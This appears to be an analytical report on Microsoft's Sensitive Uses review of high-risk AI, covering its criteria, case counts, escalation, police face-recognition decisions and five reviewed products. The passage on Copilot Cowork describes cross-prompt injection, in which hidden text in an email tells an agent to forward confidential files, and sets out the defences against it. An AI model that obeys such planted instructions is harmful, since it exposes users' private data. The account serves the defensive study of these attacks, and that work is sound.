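# Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review of high-risk AI

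## What must be reported for review, and how many cases there are

Sensitive Uses is an internal Microsoft program that reviews AI projects that could seriously harm people. Employees who build or deploy an AI system must report it to the program if its use or misuse could foreseeably affect someone's life opportunities, injure them, or interfere with their human rights. Specialists then examine the project and set requirements that often go beyond the company's ordinary AI rules. The program dates from 2017, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024).

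Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs the program. It also writes the company's internal AI policies and advises product groups on AI law. For difficult cases, it has consulted a Sensitive Uses Panel of in-house experts and, in an earlier form of the process, the Aether Committee, which advises Microsoft's leadership on AI ethics. Almost everything the public knows about the program, including every case count, comes from Microsoft's own transparency reports, blog posts, training pages and testimony to legislators.

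The reviews fall under the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's rules for building and deploying AI. Microsoft issued a first version internally in the fall of 2019 and piloted it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams, according to a post by Natasha Crampton, now its Chief Responsible AI Officer (Microsoft, 2021). The pilot teams sometimes struggled with how open-ended it was and wanted more concrete requirements. Microsoft published a revised Standard in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and restructured it in 2025–26. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the new Standard has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and, for the first time, another for AI applications that it takes from other companies and deploys. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular scenarios and can change faster,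 according to *Responsible AI in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026), the post that announced the report.

In the 2022 version of the Standard, Microsoft required teams to complete an impact assessment, a document in which they identify the harms a system might cause, and to report the system to the Office of Responsible AI if it met the definition of a sensitive use. Teams also had to recheck their systems against that definition at least once a year. This can catch products that raised no concern at launch but later gained customers or features that do.

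### The three criteria

A system is a sensitive use if it meets any one of three criteria. Microsoft was using the current wording of the criteria by its 2024 report and has barely changed it since. An older wording appears in Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training-site page that was still online in June 2026.

| Subject | Current criterion | Microsoft's current example | Older criterion | Microsoft's older examples |
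|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life opportunities | A consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities | Systems that prioritize access to healthcare | Use that might directly result in the denial of consequential services or support | Finance, housing, insurance, education, employment, healthcare |
| Injury | A risk of significant physical or psychological injury | Safety alert systems in industrial workplaces | A significant risk of physical, emotional or psychological harm | Life-or-death military decisions, safety-critical manufacturing, almost anything involving children |
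| Human rights | The potential to restrict, infringe upon or undermine a person's ability to realize their rights | Computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right to assembly | A significant restriction of personal freedom, expression, assembly, privacy and the like | Law enforcement and policing |

Most projects would presumably fall under both versions or neither, but the two differ when read literally. The older text on services covered systems that might *directly* lead to a denial. The current text covers any consequential impact, which includes a tool that only reorders a waiting list, and it adds legal status. In the injury criterion, "significant" used to describe the risk and now describes the injury, so a remote chance of a crippling accident fits the new text better than the old, while a likely but minor upset fits it worse. The current text also no longer mentions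 "emotional" harm. The older human rights criterion required a significant restriction, but the current one covers any potential to restrict.

On balance, the definition has widened, but it no longer includes the concrete lists. Those were useful to a salesperson who had never considered that a home insurance project could cause problems for people.

Microsoft staff have supplied some of that detail in person. In Information Age's *How does the Microsoft Office of Responsible AI ensure compliance?*, Crampton counted privacy as a human right and gave the example of city-wide surveillance in a country with a weak human rights record. In testimony to a Canadian House of Commons committee, available on openparliament.ca, a Microsoft witness named employment and education as life opportunities. The witness's examples for safety were critical infrastructure and systems that vulnerable people might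 use.

The three criteria concern what a system could do to a person, not how large or capable its model is, so a simple scoring formula for hospital appointments can qualify while a powerful model with a harmless job may not. Microsoft deals with dangerous model capabilities under a separate policy, its Frontier Governance Framework. The criteria more closely resemble the "high-risk" categories that legislators have started to write into law, and in its 2026 report Microsoft describes the program as an early indicator of which products may fall into those categories. The company is trying to fit legal concepts from fields such as law enforcement, mental health and biometric identification into one internal understanding of elevated risk.

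### Restricted and unsupported uses

A project involving a sensitive use needs a review, but it may still go ahead. Microsoft has a separate category, restricted uses, for those it limits or forbids. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its answers to a voluntary international questionnaire that the OECD publishes, defines restricted uses as those subject to specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment. The Office of Responsible AI defines these uses and periodically updates the definitions.

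The same filing defines unsupported uses as foreseeable uses for which Microsoft did not design or evaluate a system, or which it recommends that customers avoid. The label therefore applies to a use of a particular product. For example, if a clinic dictated drug doses into a tool built to transcribe office meetings, that use would be unsupported because nobody had tested the tool for it, even though there is nothing wrong with transcribing drug doses by machine. But a restriction applies to a kind of use, whichever product is involved.

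Whether a restricted use can go ahead depends on which rules apply. The 2022 Standard required a team with a restricted use to record it in the impact assessment and follow the requirements for that use, which implies that some could go ahead on conditions. Under the 2026 rules for deploying other companies' AI applications, Microsoft writes, deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed", while sensitive uses go to review to determine whether they need further safeguards.

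Sensitive Uses reviews have led to some new red lines, as Microsoft wrote in 2021. Other new restrictions follow from law. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company created restricted uses to match the practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring. The company surveyed its engineering teams to find systems already on the market that might involve a prohibited practice, and it kept the screening questions in its internal workflow tool for new systems.

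### The caseload since 2019

Microsoft's running total of reviews begins in July 2019. It leaves out roughly the first two years of the program, including a review that led the company to rule out one police use of facial recognition in 2018. By January 2021, Microsoft had processed over 200 reviews. It noted an increase from March 2020, as its teams and customers looked for ways to use AI against the effects of Covid-19.

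In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft said it had received over 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. Nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases involved generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or audio.

Microsoft reported that generative AI's share of cases rose to 77 percent in 2024. Health and life sciences submitted more cases than any other field. These were typically administrative and decision-support tools for clinicians and educational tools for patients, and they often met both the life-opportunities and the injury criteria. Cases involving AI for scientific research also increased from earlier years. The Sensitive Uses section of the 2025 report doesn't include a total, and neither does the post announcing the report, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025), so the 77 percent cannot be converted into a number of cases.

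In 2026, Microsoft again published a total, reporting over 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. Subtracting one published figure from another gives the number of submissions for the years in between.

| Period | Cases | Cases per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2021 | over 200 | about 130 | Microsoft, 2021 post |
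| January 2021 to December 2022 | about 400 | about 200 | 900, less 300, less 200 |
| 2023 | 300 | 300 | Microsoft, 2024 report |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | about 550 | about 370 | 1,900, less 450, less 900 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | over 450 | over 450 | Microsoft, 2026 report |

The two derived rows are based on the assumption that the 2024 report's count of 900 stops at the end of 2023. This is likely, since Microsoft gave a separate figure for the whole of 2023 and dated its staff training figure to 31 December. If the count instead ran up to publication in May 2024, the 550 cases would span about 14 months, or about 470 a year, and the latest year would show no growth.

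The counts are also rounded, so "over 900" could mean anything from 900 to 999. If "over 1,900" and "450+" are equally loose, the number of cases in the gap between the reports could be anywhere from about 400 to about 650, or 270 to 430 a year. The steady climb in the table therefore comes partly from treating rounded numbers as exact. The safest comparison is between the only two annual figures that Microsoft stated outright, 300 in 2023 and more than 450 in the latest year, a rise of about half. Microsoft may be building more high-risk AI, or its employees may have become better at reporting it.

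It is also unclear what counts as one case. Microsoft wrote in its 2024 report that it had "received" 900 submissions, and in its 2026 report that it had "processed" 1,900. In the 2026 report, it also described the latest 450 as cases "submitted", cases "reviewed" and reviews it "supported". These terms may not all refer to the same thing. When the makers of one security product submitted it, the Sensitive Uses team first had to confirm that it met the criteria, so some submissions may fail at that step and never get a full review. A case also doesn't always correspond to one project. On the company's training page, one police customer's request for facial recognition was submitted as three use cases.

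### Agents and custom projects

More than 30 percent of the cases in Microsoft's latest figures on sensitive uses, from 2026, involved AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. That is at least 135 or so cases. The category includes agents that operate a computer as a person would and what Microsoft calls "autonomy in productivity contexts". The 2026 figures do not include the share of cases involving generative AI, which Microsoft had featured twice before.

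Nearly 30 percent of the cases, or about 135, were custom solutions, which are AI systems that Microsoft builds for one customer. Of these, nearly 21 percent (about 28) were in healthcare and life sciences, and 10 percent (13 or 14) were in financial services. The remaining 90 or so custom projects, more than two thirds, have no published breakdown by industry. The health percentage covers only custom work, while the previous year's ranking, in which health was the largest field, covered all cases, so the two figures don't show a decline. The new percentage would not include Copilot Health, a consumer product that went through review in the same period.

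Microsoft writes that Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, qualified for review "because of" its agentic capabilities. It does not name the criterion the agent met, and none of the three criteria mentions autonomy. Perhaps the company reasons that giving an agent access to someone's mailbox makes harmful misuse more foreseeable, which would meet an existing criterion, or perhaps reviewers now treat autonomy as a sufficient reason for review.

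### The generative AI release review

A second, much larger process provides some evidence on that point. Before Microsoft releases a generative AI product or feature, the responsible team must take its plans for managing risk to a release review, whether or not the product is a sensitive use. By Microsoft's count, this review handled more than 1,300 cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026. To cope with the volume, the company now has employees answer a few factual questions about a release, and an automated system routes them to the requirements that fit its level of risk. Here too, there are more cases than products, because a team may return when it upgrades the model behind an existing application, as more teams did in 2024.

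A generative product that meets one of the three criteria belongs in both processes. Microsoft does not state how many do, so adding the two totals would count some products twice. Even if all of the roughly 450 sensitive cases in the latest year were also release cases, they would make up less than a fifth of the 2,500 release cases.

Agents accounted for about 750 of the release cases, or 30 percent, and for only a slightly larger share of the sensitive cases. Autonomy alone therefore does not appear to make a product sensitive. If it did, agents should make up a far larger share of the sensitive cases. Unless single Sensitive Uses reviews covered many releases, most of the agents that Microsoft cleared for release that year never went through one.

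## How a case is reviewed and escalated

A Sensitive Uses review begins when a Microsoft employee reports a project. The employee may be a salesperson who has heard what a customer wants, or an engineer who notices a problem while filling in an impact assessment. Daniel Kluttz, who runs the Sensitive Uses team, explained on Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that teams must consider the three criteria while they are still designing a system.

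### From a report to a set of requirements

Copilot for Security, a tool that helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, is the clearest example of the first steps. According to Microsoft's 2024 report, its makers realized during their impact assessment that it might be a sensitive use, and they submitted it for review early in product development with help from a Responsible AI Champion. Champions are employees in engineering and sales groups who spot issues and help their colleagues apply the AI rules. Senior leaders pick them from their own organizations.

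According to Microsoft's training page, employees report a case through a central submission tool, which routes it to their local Champion. The Champion gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the project team, follows a guided process to assess how the system would affect individuals and society, and checks past cases for guidance on similar scenarios. Cases that lack such guidance or need more expertise are escalated.

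Precedent can therefore affect how much oversight a case gets. Kluttz said on the podcast that a new variation on a familiar use may need less oversight than a use that carries a new risk. This saves time, but it makes the level of oversight depend heavily on which earlier case the reviewer chooses for comparison. For example, face recognition at an office door and at a stadium gate could run on the same software but put very different people at risk.

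In more recent accounts, the central Sensitive Uses team leads from the start. Microsoft's 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* describes how this team triages each report with the project team, its Champion and other people involved. The reviewers first decide whether the project meets the criteria. If it does, they study the impact assessment and product documentation, meet repeatedly with the developers, and consult specialists elsewhere in the company.

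Reviewers then map the risks by working out what could go wrong and for whom. What they look at depends on the field. In healthcare, Microsoft wrote in its 2025 report, reviews often focus on how to test a feature's accuracy, both in the lab and in use, and how to stop people from relying on it too much. For scientific research tools, reviewers typically build a detailed threat model, which describes how someone could misuse the work, and design safeguards around it. For the agent Copilot Cowork, they worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks products as an adversary would.

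The review ends with requirements specific to the project. In 2023, Microsoft described these as the team's requirements "for the project to move forward" and as additions to the Responsible AI Standard. By 2025, it wrote that they "often" go beyond the Standard. Kluttz described them as applying the general rules to a specific use. Some requirements may therefore be new obligations, while others may only make an existing one more specific, for example by naming the person who must approve an agent's emails when the general rule requires human oversight.

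A review can also end with Microsoft turning the project down or advising the team not to proceed. Microsoft can review a product more than once. For example, Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice, went through several reviews as the company made it more widely available.

### The team and the panel

The Sensitive Uses team includes people with backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, product management, public policy, international relations, user research, data science, social science and law. Some were diplomats or academics before they joined. Kluttz is a sociologist and former lawyer who came from Berkeley in 2019.

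Particularly high-impact cases go to the Sensitive Uses Panel. In 2023, Microsoft said that the Panel also took novel cases and that its members were company experts from engineering, research, human rights, policy, legal and customer-facing organizations around the world. Microsoft's 2025 description mentions professionals from research, policy and engineering who know about human rights, social science, privacy and security, but not legal or customer-facing staff. The membership may have changed, or Microsoft may have just shortened the description. The Sensitive Uses section of the 2026 report does not mention the Panel.

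Everyone in these descriptions works for Microsoft. Outsiders sometimes help with testing. For example, external red teams tested the voice feature of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot during its review. But Microsoft does not describe outsiders as helping to decide the outcome.

Kluttz called the team an "internal consulting and oversight function". The consulting role makes engineers more likely to bring half-finished ideas to the team, because the reviewers will help fix them. But the two roles can conflict, since reviewers spend months helping to shape a product that they may later have to reject.

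### The older ladder, and who has the last word

The Aether Committee was involved in these reviews before the Office of Responsible AI existed. Microsoft's start dates for the program differ. Its 2024 report gives 2017, the 2023 paper dates the program's start under Aether to 2018, and Kluttz counted from 2019, when the Office took it over. In the older process, Aether's experts were the next step above the Champion.

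| Step | Older process | Newer process |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Central tool, then the local Champion | Office of Responsible AI, where the Sensitive Uses team triages the case |
| Gathering facts | Champion, with the Office and the project team | Sensitive Uses team, with the project team and the Champion |
| Harder cases | Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group | In-house specialists, then the Sensitive Uses Panel |
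| Further escalation | Aether Committee, which advises the Senior Leadership Team | Not stated |
| Final decision on novel, high-impact cases | Senior Leadership Team | Not stated |

The main change is that a central team of specialists now does much of what the Champion used to do. This should make decisions more consistent, because the same people see cases from the whole company.

Microsoft's training page still describes the older process. Microsoft reworded the page between June 2024 and June 2026 but kept the Aether steps, although it had been writing publicly about the Panel since May 2023. The page is probably out of date, but Aether's experts may still hear some cases, since the 2025 report lists Aether among the groups that help identify and manage AI risks.

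The bottom two rows of the table matter more than the change of names. Under the older process, senior leadership decided novel, high-impact cases. The recent accounts do not specify who makes the final decision, or what happens when a product group objects to a requirement. The decision may fall to the Responsible AI Council, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead together. The Council meets quarterly, and its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business. But in its 2026 report, Microsoft describes the Council as overseeing the program, not as ruling on cases. If the Council does decide disputes, its members may include the vice president whose product is under review.

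Owen Larter of Microsoft told a Canadian House of Commons committee that when a system meets one of the criteria, a governance team of researchers, engineers, and legal and policy staff will "review whether we can move forward", according to the record on openparliament.ca. This implies that the team can stop a project, but it is unclear whether someone more senior can overrule it.

### Face recognition for police and prisons

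The training page also describes one case from start to finish. A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft to develop a face recognition system to supplement its existing identity checks. The agency wanted to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The Champion assessed the risks with the Office of Responsible AI, Microsoft's account teams and the customer. They escalated all three uses to the Aether working group, which decided on each one separately.

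The group refused to support the traffic stops because it thought neither the technology nor the "broader ecosystem", which presumably includes laws and police procedures, was mature enough to limit the harm when the system made mistakes. Microsoft adds that identifying people in uncontrolled settings can lead to wrongful arrests, and that AI is more likely to misidentify women and minorities.

The employee reported a plan to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, which could mean comparing a face with one licence photo. But the working group ruled on a plan to identify "persons of interest", which means searching for the face in a list of many people. Searching a list is riskier because each extra face adds another chance of a false match. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the fact-finding revealed that the agency wanted more than the first report suggested, which would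 be a good reason to have that step.

For the two uses inside the prison, Microsoft agreed to design and develop a proof of concept, a trial version that shows whether an idea works. It set these conditions:

- Safeguards had to keep people in appropriate control of the system.
- Microsoft and the customer had to be able to give each other feedback.
- The customer had to train the staff who would use the system.
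- The customer had to come back to Microsoft before deploying it for anything else.

The last condition is the most useful for preventing a gradual spread from the prison to the street. But it relies on the customer to comply, and Microsoft does not describe how it would check compliance.

Even in this case, it is hard to tell who decided. Microsoft describes the working group's general role as providing "insight and recommendations", but in this example the group itself determined that Microsoft wouldn't support the traffic stops. Microsoft then explained its concerns to the customer, who "decided not to pursue" that use. By then, the customer could do little else except find another supplier.

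Microsoft also turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras during patrols, after the Sensitive Uses review found this use premature, according to *Governing AI*. Smith had described the request earlier at a Stanford University conference, saying that officers wanted to scan the face of anyone they pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects, according to a Reuters report in VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*. He said in the same talk that Microsoft had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison, where the setting would be limited and the technology would improve safety. He also said the company had refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated "not free".

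The California case closely resembles the one on the training page, but none of these sources connects them, so they could be one case or two. Both involve traffic stops, Microsoft called both uses premature, and both accounts mention a prison. But the training page doesn't mention California or body cameras, and Smith did not say that the prison and the police belonged to the same customer. A Microsoft spokesman declined to name the customers the company had turned down.

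Company leaders later set a broader limit than any single review had. In June 2020, Smith said Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law to govern it (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). The pledge covered only US police departments. Larter told the Canadian committee that Microsoft makes facial recognition available for law enforcement and security uses, subject to a Sensitive Uses review (openparliament.ca). A police request outside the pledge would therefore still depend on the facts of the case.

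### Where a case can go missing

All of these steps depend on someone making the report, which Microsoft trains its staff to do. Microsoft wrote in 2021 that more than 145,000 employees had learned about the process in a mandatory course in 2020. But employees who completed the course may still not recognize a sensitive use months later, during a sale. The people best placed to notice a problem often most want the project to go ahead, and the Champion who advises them works in the same part of the company.

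Experts examine generative AI products again in the release review, and Microsoft requires that high-impact uses of these products be identified for additional review. A conventional scoring model doesn't go through that process, so if its makers misjudge it in their impact assessment, there may be nobody else to catch the mistake. An employee who disagrees with their team can also complain. Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy and process in the year before its 2026 report, in part to cover concerns about AI.

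The criteria also require employees to foresee misuse, which is hard with a general-purpose tool. In its 2024 report, Microsoft gave the example of a chatbot that answers questions about workplace benefits. If someone asks it about a colleague's performance, it may invent a plausible but false answer. Microsoft wrote that it learned about this kind of risk from the increase in generative AI cases, so the first team to build such a chatbot might reasonably have seen no reason to report it.

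Finally, employees have to interpret words such as "significant" and "consequential" in the same way. The Sensitive Uses team checks every submission against the criteria, so it can correct someone who reports too much, but not someone who reports too little, because it never sees the unreported cases. Microsoft therefore can't tell from the number of submissions how many sensitive projects it has missed.

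The growing caseload may add to the problem. The team handled almost 150 cases in the eleven months to May 2023, about a third of its latest annual count. Unless the team has grown at a similar pace, it must give each case less attention or settle more by precedent.

### What the 2026 rules add

Two of the 2026 changes concern how employees identify risk. Under the new chapter for AI that Microsoft develops, the first core requirement for every model, platform service and application is to "know" the technology. Teams must determine whether it has capabilities or uses that call for further risk assessment. They do this at the start of the work, when the design is easier to change.

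The other change is that Microsoft now uses factual questions to route generative AI releases automatically. Microsoft says this helps non-experts understand the initial risk of what they are building. Two employees are more likely to agree on whether a product can send emails than on whether it could cause significant psychological injury. But a badly written rule will misroute every similar product. Microsoft has added quality checks to make sure the assessments fit the products.

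Microsoft describes this routing only for the release review. Sensitive Uses reviews still rely on the three criteria, which would be difficult to replace entirely with factual questions. For example, a questionnaire can establish that a camera system will operate in a public square, but someone still has to judge whether it could discourage people from protesting there.

The new chapter on other companies' AI applications extends the formal check to software that Microsoft didn't build, whether it is for the company's employees or offered to outside users through Microsoft's websites and products. The program already covered systems that Microsoft deployed as well as those it developed, but teams now have a set procedure. They must assess whether the application is a sensitive or restricted use and examine the developer's documentation, including its intended uses, limitations and potential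 for misuse. If Microsoft's recruiters wanted to buy a tool that ranks job applicants, it would presumably need a review because it would affect people's access to employment, even though another company had designed and tested it.

Teams then evaluate the risks of their own deployment, reduce them where appropriate, and document the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. They also record the application's intended uses and known limitations in an internal registry. Reviewers will usually know less about a bought application than about one Microsoft built, and may have to rely on what the seller chose to document. The report's four examples of responsible deployment all involve Microsoft's own products, so no public example yet shows the procedure applied to another company's product.

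## What the reviews led to

Microsoft has described five products that went through a Sensitive Uses review, one in its 2024 transparency report and two each in its 2025 and 2026 reports. Each account covers the risks that came up and the safeguards the product team added. Microsoft also says that some company-wide rules came from the program.

| Product | What it does | Main risks | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
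| Copilot for Security (2024 report) | Helps analysts investigate cyberattacks | Exposure to harmful content, too much trust in AI output | In phases |
| Copilot Voice (2025 report) | Lets people talk aloud with the Copilot chatbot | Imitation of a person's voice, spoken tricks to bypass safeguards | Part of the October 2024 Copilot relaunch |
| Smart Impression (2025 report) | Drafts the summary of a radiology report | Ungrounded content, meaning statements the report doesn't support | Private preview, public preview, then across the US |
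| Copilot Cowork (2026 report) | Sends emails, manages calendars and does other office tasks | Hidden instructions in material it reads, harmful content, inaccuracy | Early-access program in March 2026, general release in June |
| Copilot Health (2026 report) | Answers health questions using a person's records and wearable data | Unreliable sources, missing context | Selected US adults from May 2026 |

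### Tools for professionals

Security analysts may need to see offensive or dangerous material that a consumer chatbot would usually filter out, because a malicious script or a threatening email can be what they are investigating. Microsoft writes that the Copilot for Security team therefore let analysts control when they see such content, which the tool shows on request. The tool suggests next steps but leaves the decision to the analyst. The team also improved the product's messages to discourage overreliance, and refined its measures of how well the output matched the source data.

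As evidence, Microsoft reports that the team triaged and addressed AI issues every week during the phased release. It doesn't say how many issues the team found, how serious they were, or whether the new messages made analysts check the output more carefully. Microsoft concludes that the process produced a "more secure, transparent, and trustworthy" product, but it gives no measurements to support this.

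More information is available about Smart Impression. After recording findings from a scan, a radiologist writes an "impression", a summary that guides the patient's later care. Smart Impression drafts this summary from the findings. An ungrounded draft might mention a fracture that the radiologist never recorded. According to Microsoft, the team tested every release with automated checks and practicing radiologists, and tracked discrepancies such as added findings and missing anatomical locations.

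The team then added safeguards to meet the Sensitive Uses team's requirements. The feature runs only when the radiologist starts it with a button or voice command, and a message marks the draft as AI-generated. The draft cannot enter the patient's record until the radiologist reviews it and signs off. Requiring sign-off is stronger than a warning, which a busy user can ignore, but the software cannot ensure that the radiologist reads the draft carefully first.

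Over 100 radiologists in US community hospitals, private practices and university hospitals used the tool in a private preview, which covered 40,000 reports. In two rounds of interviews and three site visits, radiologists told the team that the results were acceptable for real use, saved time and reduced mental effort. By the end of the later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none. The remaining drafts, a little over a quarter, presumably needed heavier editing or went unused.

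These figures measure acceptance, not accuracy. Radiologists may accept a wrong draft because they are in a hurry, or rewrite a correct one because they prefer their own phrasing. Overreliance, which reviewers often look for in health cases, would raise the acceptance rate. The discrepancy results would be much better evidence, but Microsoft hasn't published them in its account of the case.

There are two smaller problems. The 40,000 reports come from the private preview and the acceptance rates from the public one, so it is unclear how many drafts the rates cover. To improve the model, the team also analyzed drafts that radiologists had accepted with few or no edits. If a radiologist had missed an error, the team could have mistaken a bad draft for a good one.

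### Tools for the public

People who use Copilot Voice or Copilot Health usually can't check the output as a specialist would, so the product has to do more of the checking.

Copilot Voice uses the audio abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Red teams from inside and outside Microsoft tested both the model and the finished application, with and without extra safeguards. The product team then ran larger tests using conversations from human evaluators and adversarial conversations generated by language models. People read the text or listened to the audio to check the automated scores.

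To stop the system from imitating someone, Microsoft compares its speech with the voices a user can choose from and blocks speech that differs significantly from all of them. The advantage is that the system doesn't have to recognize whose voice it is copying. But an imitation of someone who happens to sound like one of the approved voices might get through. The check would also miss imitations if the threshold for a significant difference were too loose, and would interrupt ordinary conversations if it were too strict.

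Microsoft does not report how often the model imitated people before or after this change, or how often the block stops harmless speech. The team's tests with and without safeguards could have provided at least the imitation rates.

Copilot Health could give an answer that was factually correct but wrong for the person who asked. Microsoft gives the example of someone who asks about calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight, when the two together can point to a blood clot. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent, such as how long a symptom has lasted and how severe it is.

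The other main risk was that the product would draw on poor sources, such as an unknown person's blog. To identify credible health sources, the team adopted a National Academy of Medicine framework originally written for social media. For more than 500 common conditions and treatments, the product also shows answer cards written by Harvard Health. The cards probably offer the best protection, because the model doesn't write the text. In other answers, the model can still misstate what a good source says.

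Members of the public and over 250 licensed clinicians from more than two dozen countries evaluated the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and overall safety. Clinical and safety experts helped design automated tests, which also covered accuracy. The testing was extensive, but Microsoft doesn't report the results, such as how often the product asked the right follow-up question or failed to send someone with an urgent symptom to a doctor.

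The limited release is easier to assess. Microsoft restricted the product to selected US users aged 18 and older, to match the demographics of participants in its earlier user research. This reduces the risk of the product behaving unexpectedly with a group the team never studied, such as children.

### An agent with access to email

Copilot Cowork can act on what it reads, which makes it vulnerable to cross-prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a document, email or web page in the hope that an AI system will follow them. For example, an attacker might use invisible text in an email to tell the agent to forward confidential files.

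Microsoft's main safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts. Microsoft writes that every action that sends or modifies content needs the user's explicit approval, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. Under this exception, someone who asks Cowork to reply to all of the day's emails may have given permission for dozens of messages they will never see. An instruction in one of those emails could change what the agent writes.

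Several other measures limit the damage. Cowork can access only what its user can, although an employee's mailbox alone may contain a lot of information worth stealing. It treats outside data with caution and warns the user when it detects a possible prompt injection. It also tells recipients that AI helped produce a message, and refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics.

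The team tested how well Cowork resisted injections and other attacks, avoided harmful output and stuck to its task. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance across these risk areas while maintaining performance", but gives no figures and doesn't name the baseline, which could be an earlier version, another product or the same agent before the team added safeguards. Even a large improvement could leave users exposed, because an attacker can send the same trick to thousands of mailboxes and only needs it to work occasionally.

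Microsoft doesn't say which of the three criteria Cowork or the other four products met. Smart Impression probably met those for life opportunities and injury, which health tools often meet together. The criteria for Copilot Voice are harder to guess, because Microsoft refers only to the "novel risks" of voice and audio.

### How much the reviews changed

Many of the safeguards in these cases are standard in Microsoft's generative AI products. In its 2024 report, Microsoft lists human review of output, disclosure of AI's role, content filters, red teaming, monitoring and phased release as part of its general approach. The teams might have added all of these without a Sensitive Uses review.

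The reviews are more likely to have contributed the more unusual safeguards, such as the on-request display of harmful content in Copilot for Security, the comparison with approved voices, the sign-off before a draft enters a medical record, and Cowork's refusal to rate employees. But Microsoft says outright only in the Smart Impression case that the team added its safeguards to meet the reviewers' requirements. In the other cases, the product team may have thought of the safeguards itself, or the reviewers may have insisted on them.

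Microsoft does publish before-and-after results for some other products, which it doesn't present as Sensitive Uses cases:

- Phi-4 Multimodal is a small model that accepts speech. In red-team tests, it inferred sensitive attributes from a speaker's voice, such as personality or country of origin, in 27 percent of test prompts. A system message telling it not to do so cut this to 0.4 percent, as Microsoft reported in 2025.
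- Copilot Studio lets customers build their own chatbots. Changes to its instructions raised the pass rate for on-topic questions from 88.6 to 95.7 percent, according to Microsoft's 2024 report.

The company ran these tests itself, but a reader can see how much the safeguard helped and how much of the problem remained. None of the five Sensitive Uses cases includes a comparison like this. Microsoft may have a good reason to keep some results private. A published success rate for injection attacks could help attackers choose targets, for example, but it would be hard to make the same argument about errors in radiology drafts.

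### From single cases to general rules

The clearest policy to come out of the reviews is Limited Access, which restricts who can use some of Microsoft's more sensitive AI services. In its 2023 paper *Governing AI*, Microsoft calls the policy an "important outcome" of the Sensitive Uses process. A customer must apply, disclose an intended use that matches one of the company's predefined acceptable uses, and agree to the terms of service. Microsoft also builds technical controls into the services.

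Custom Neural Voice, Microsoft's voice-copying service, went through several reviews. Microsoft limited access to it, set out acceptable uses in an application form, and required the speaker's consent. Technical checks help ensure that the speaker actively takes part when a customer creates the synthetic voice. These controls make it harder to clone a stranger's voice from a recording, but people who are about to lose their voice can still save a copy of it.

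By 2025, Microsoft was also applying Limited Access to facial recognition and to full control over the content filters in Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Government agencies had to meet strict criteria to get facial recognition. Customers could not use synthetic voices to impersonate political figures in misleading ways. Microsoft may also ask customers to reconfirm that the information in their applications is still accurate.

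The policy seems to have become narrower in one respect. In 2024, Microsoft wrote that customers had to register and attest to an approved use to get any access to Azure OpenAI Service. The 2025 examples include only full control over the service's filters, so Microsoft may have dropped the requirement for ordinary access or may just not have listed it as an example.

A general rule like this saves reviewers from considering every request from scratch. But it depends on customers describing their plans honestly, and a customer who lies on the form might lie again when asked to confirm it.

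Microsoft also learned from the reviews that AI systems could make ungrounded inferences about people, which was the problem with the workplace benefits chatbot. In 2024, Microsoft listed three ways to prevent this: tell the chatbot which questions to answer, base its responses on the right data, and keep private data separate. A year later, the company was offering customers an automated test for "ungrounded personal attributes" in text. Cowork's refusal to evaluate employees addresses a similar danger. Microsoft doesn't say that the test or the refusal came from the earlier reviews, but the connection is plausible.

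The Sensitive Uses team writes what Microsoft calls "early steer" guidance for technology that is too new for formal rules. The team looks for patterns in its cases, talks to researchers and product strategists, and follows new developments in AI. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, it drafted guidance on audio systems, image editing and agents in 2024. Engineers can use the guidance while the company develops a policy, which can take much longer than building a product. Microsoft's reports list these subjects but don't include the guidance itself, so outsiders can't check how demanding it is or whether Copilot Voice and Cowork followed it.

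Microsoft says its Emerging Technologies program began in 2025. The program examines new capabilities, such as AI memory and agents that operate a computer, for risks that existing policy may not cover. The team had already drafted guidance of this kind in 2024, so the program probably formalized existing work. The restructured Responsible AI Standard makes it easier to turn such guidance into requirements for particular scenarios.

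The new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which covers social and emotional conversations with AI, is one of these sets of scenario rules. It requires techniques to keep the AI from acting human, sets boundaries to help users avoid emotional entanglement, and adds stronger protections for young people. Microsoft had written in its 2025 report that the Sensitive Uses team drew on research into chatbots and emotional support when writing early guidance. That work may have led to the policy, but Microsoft doesn't say so.

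### Which cases Microsoft publishes

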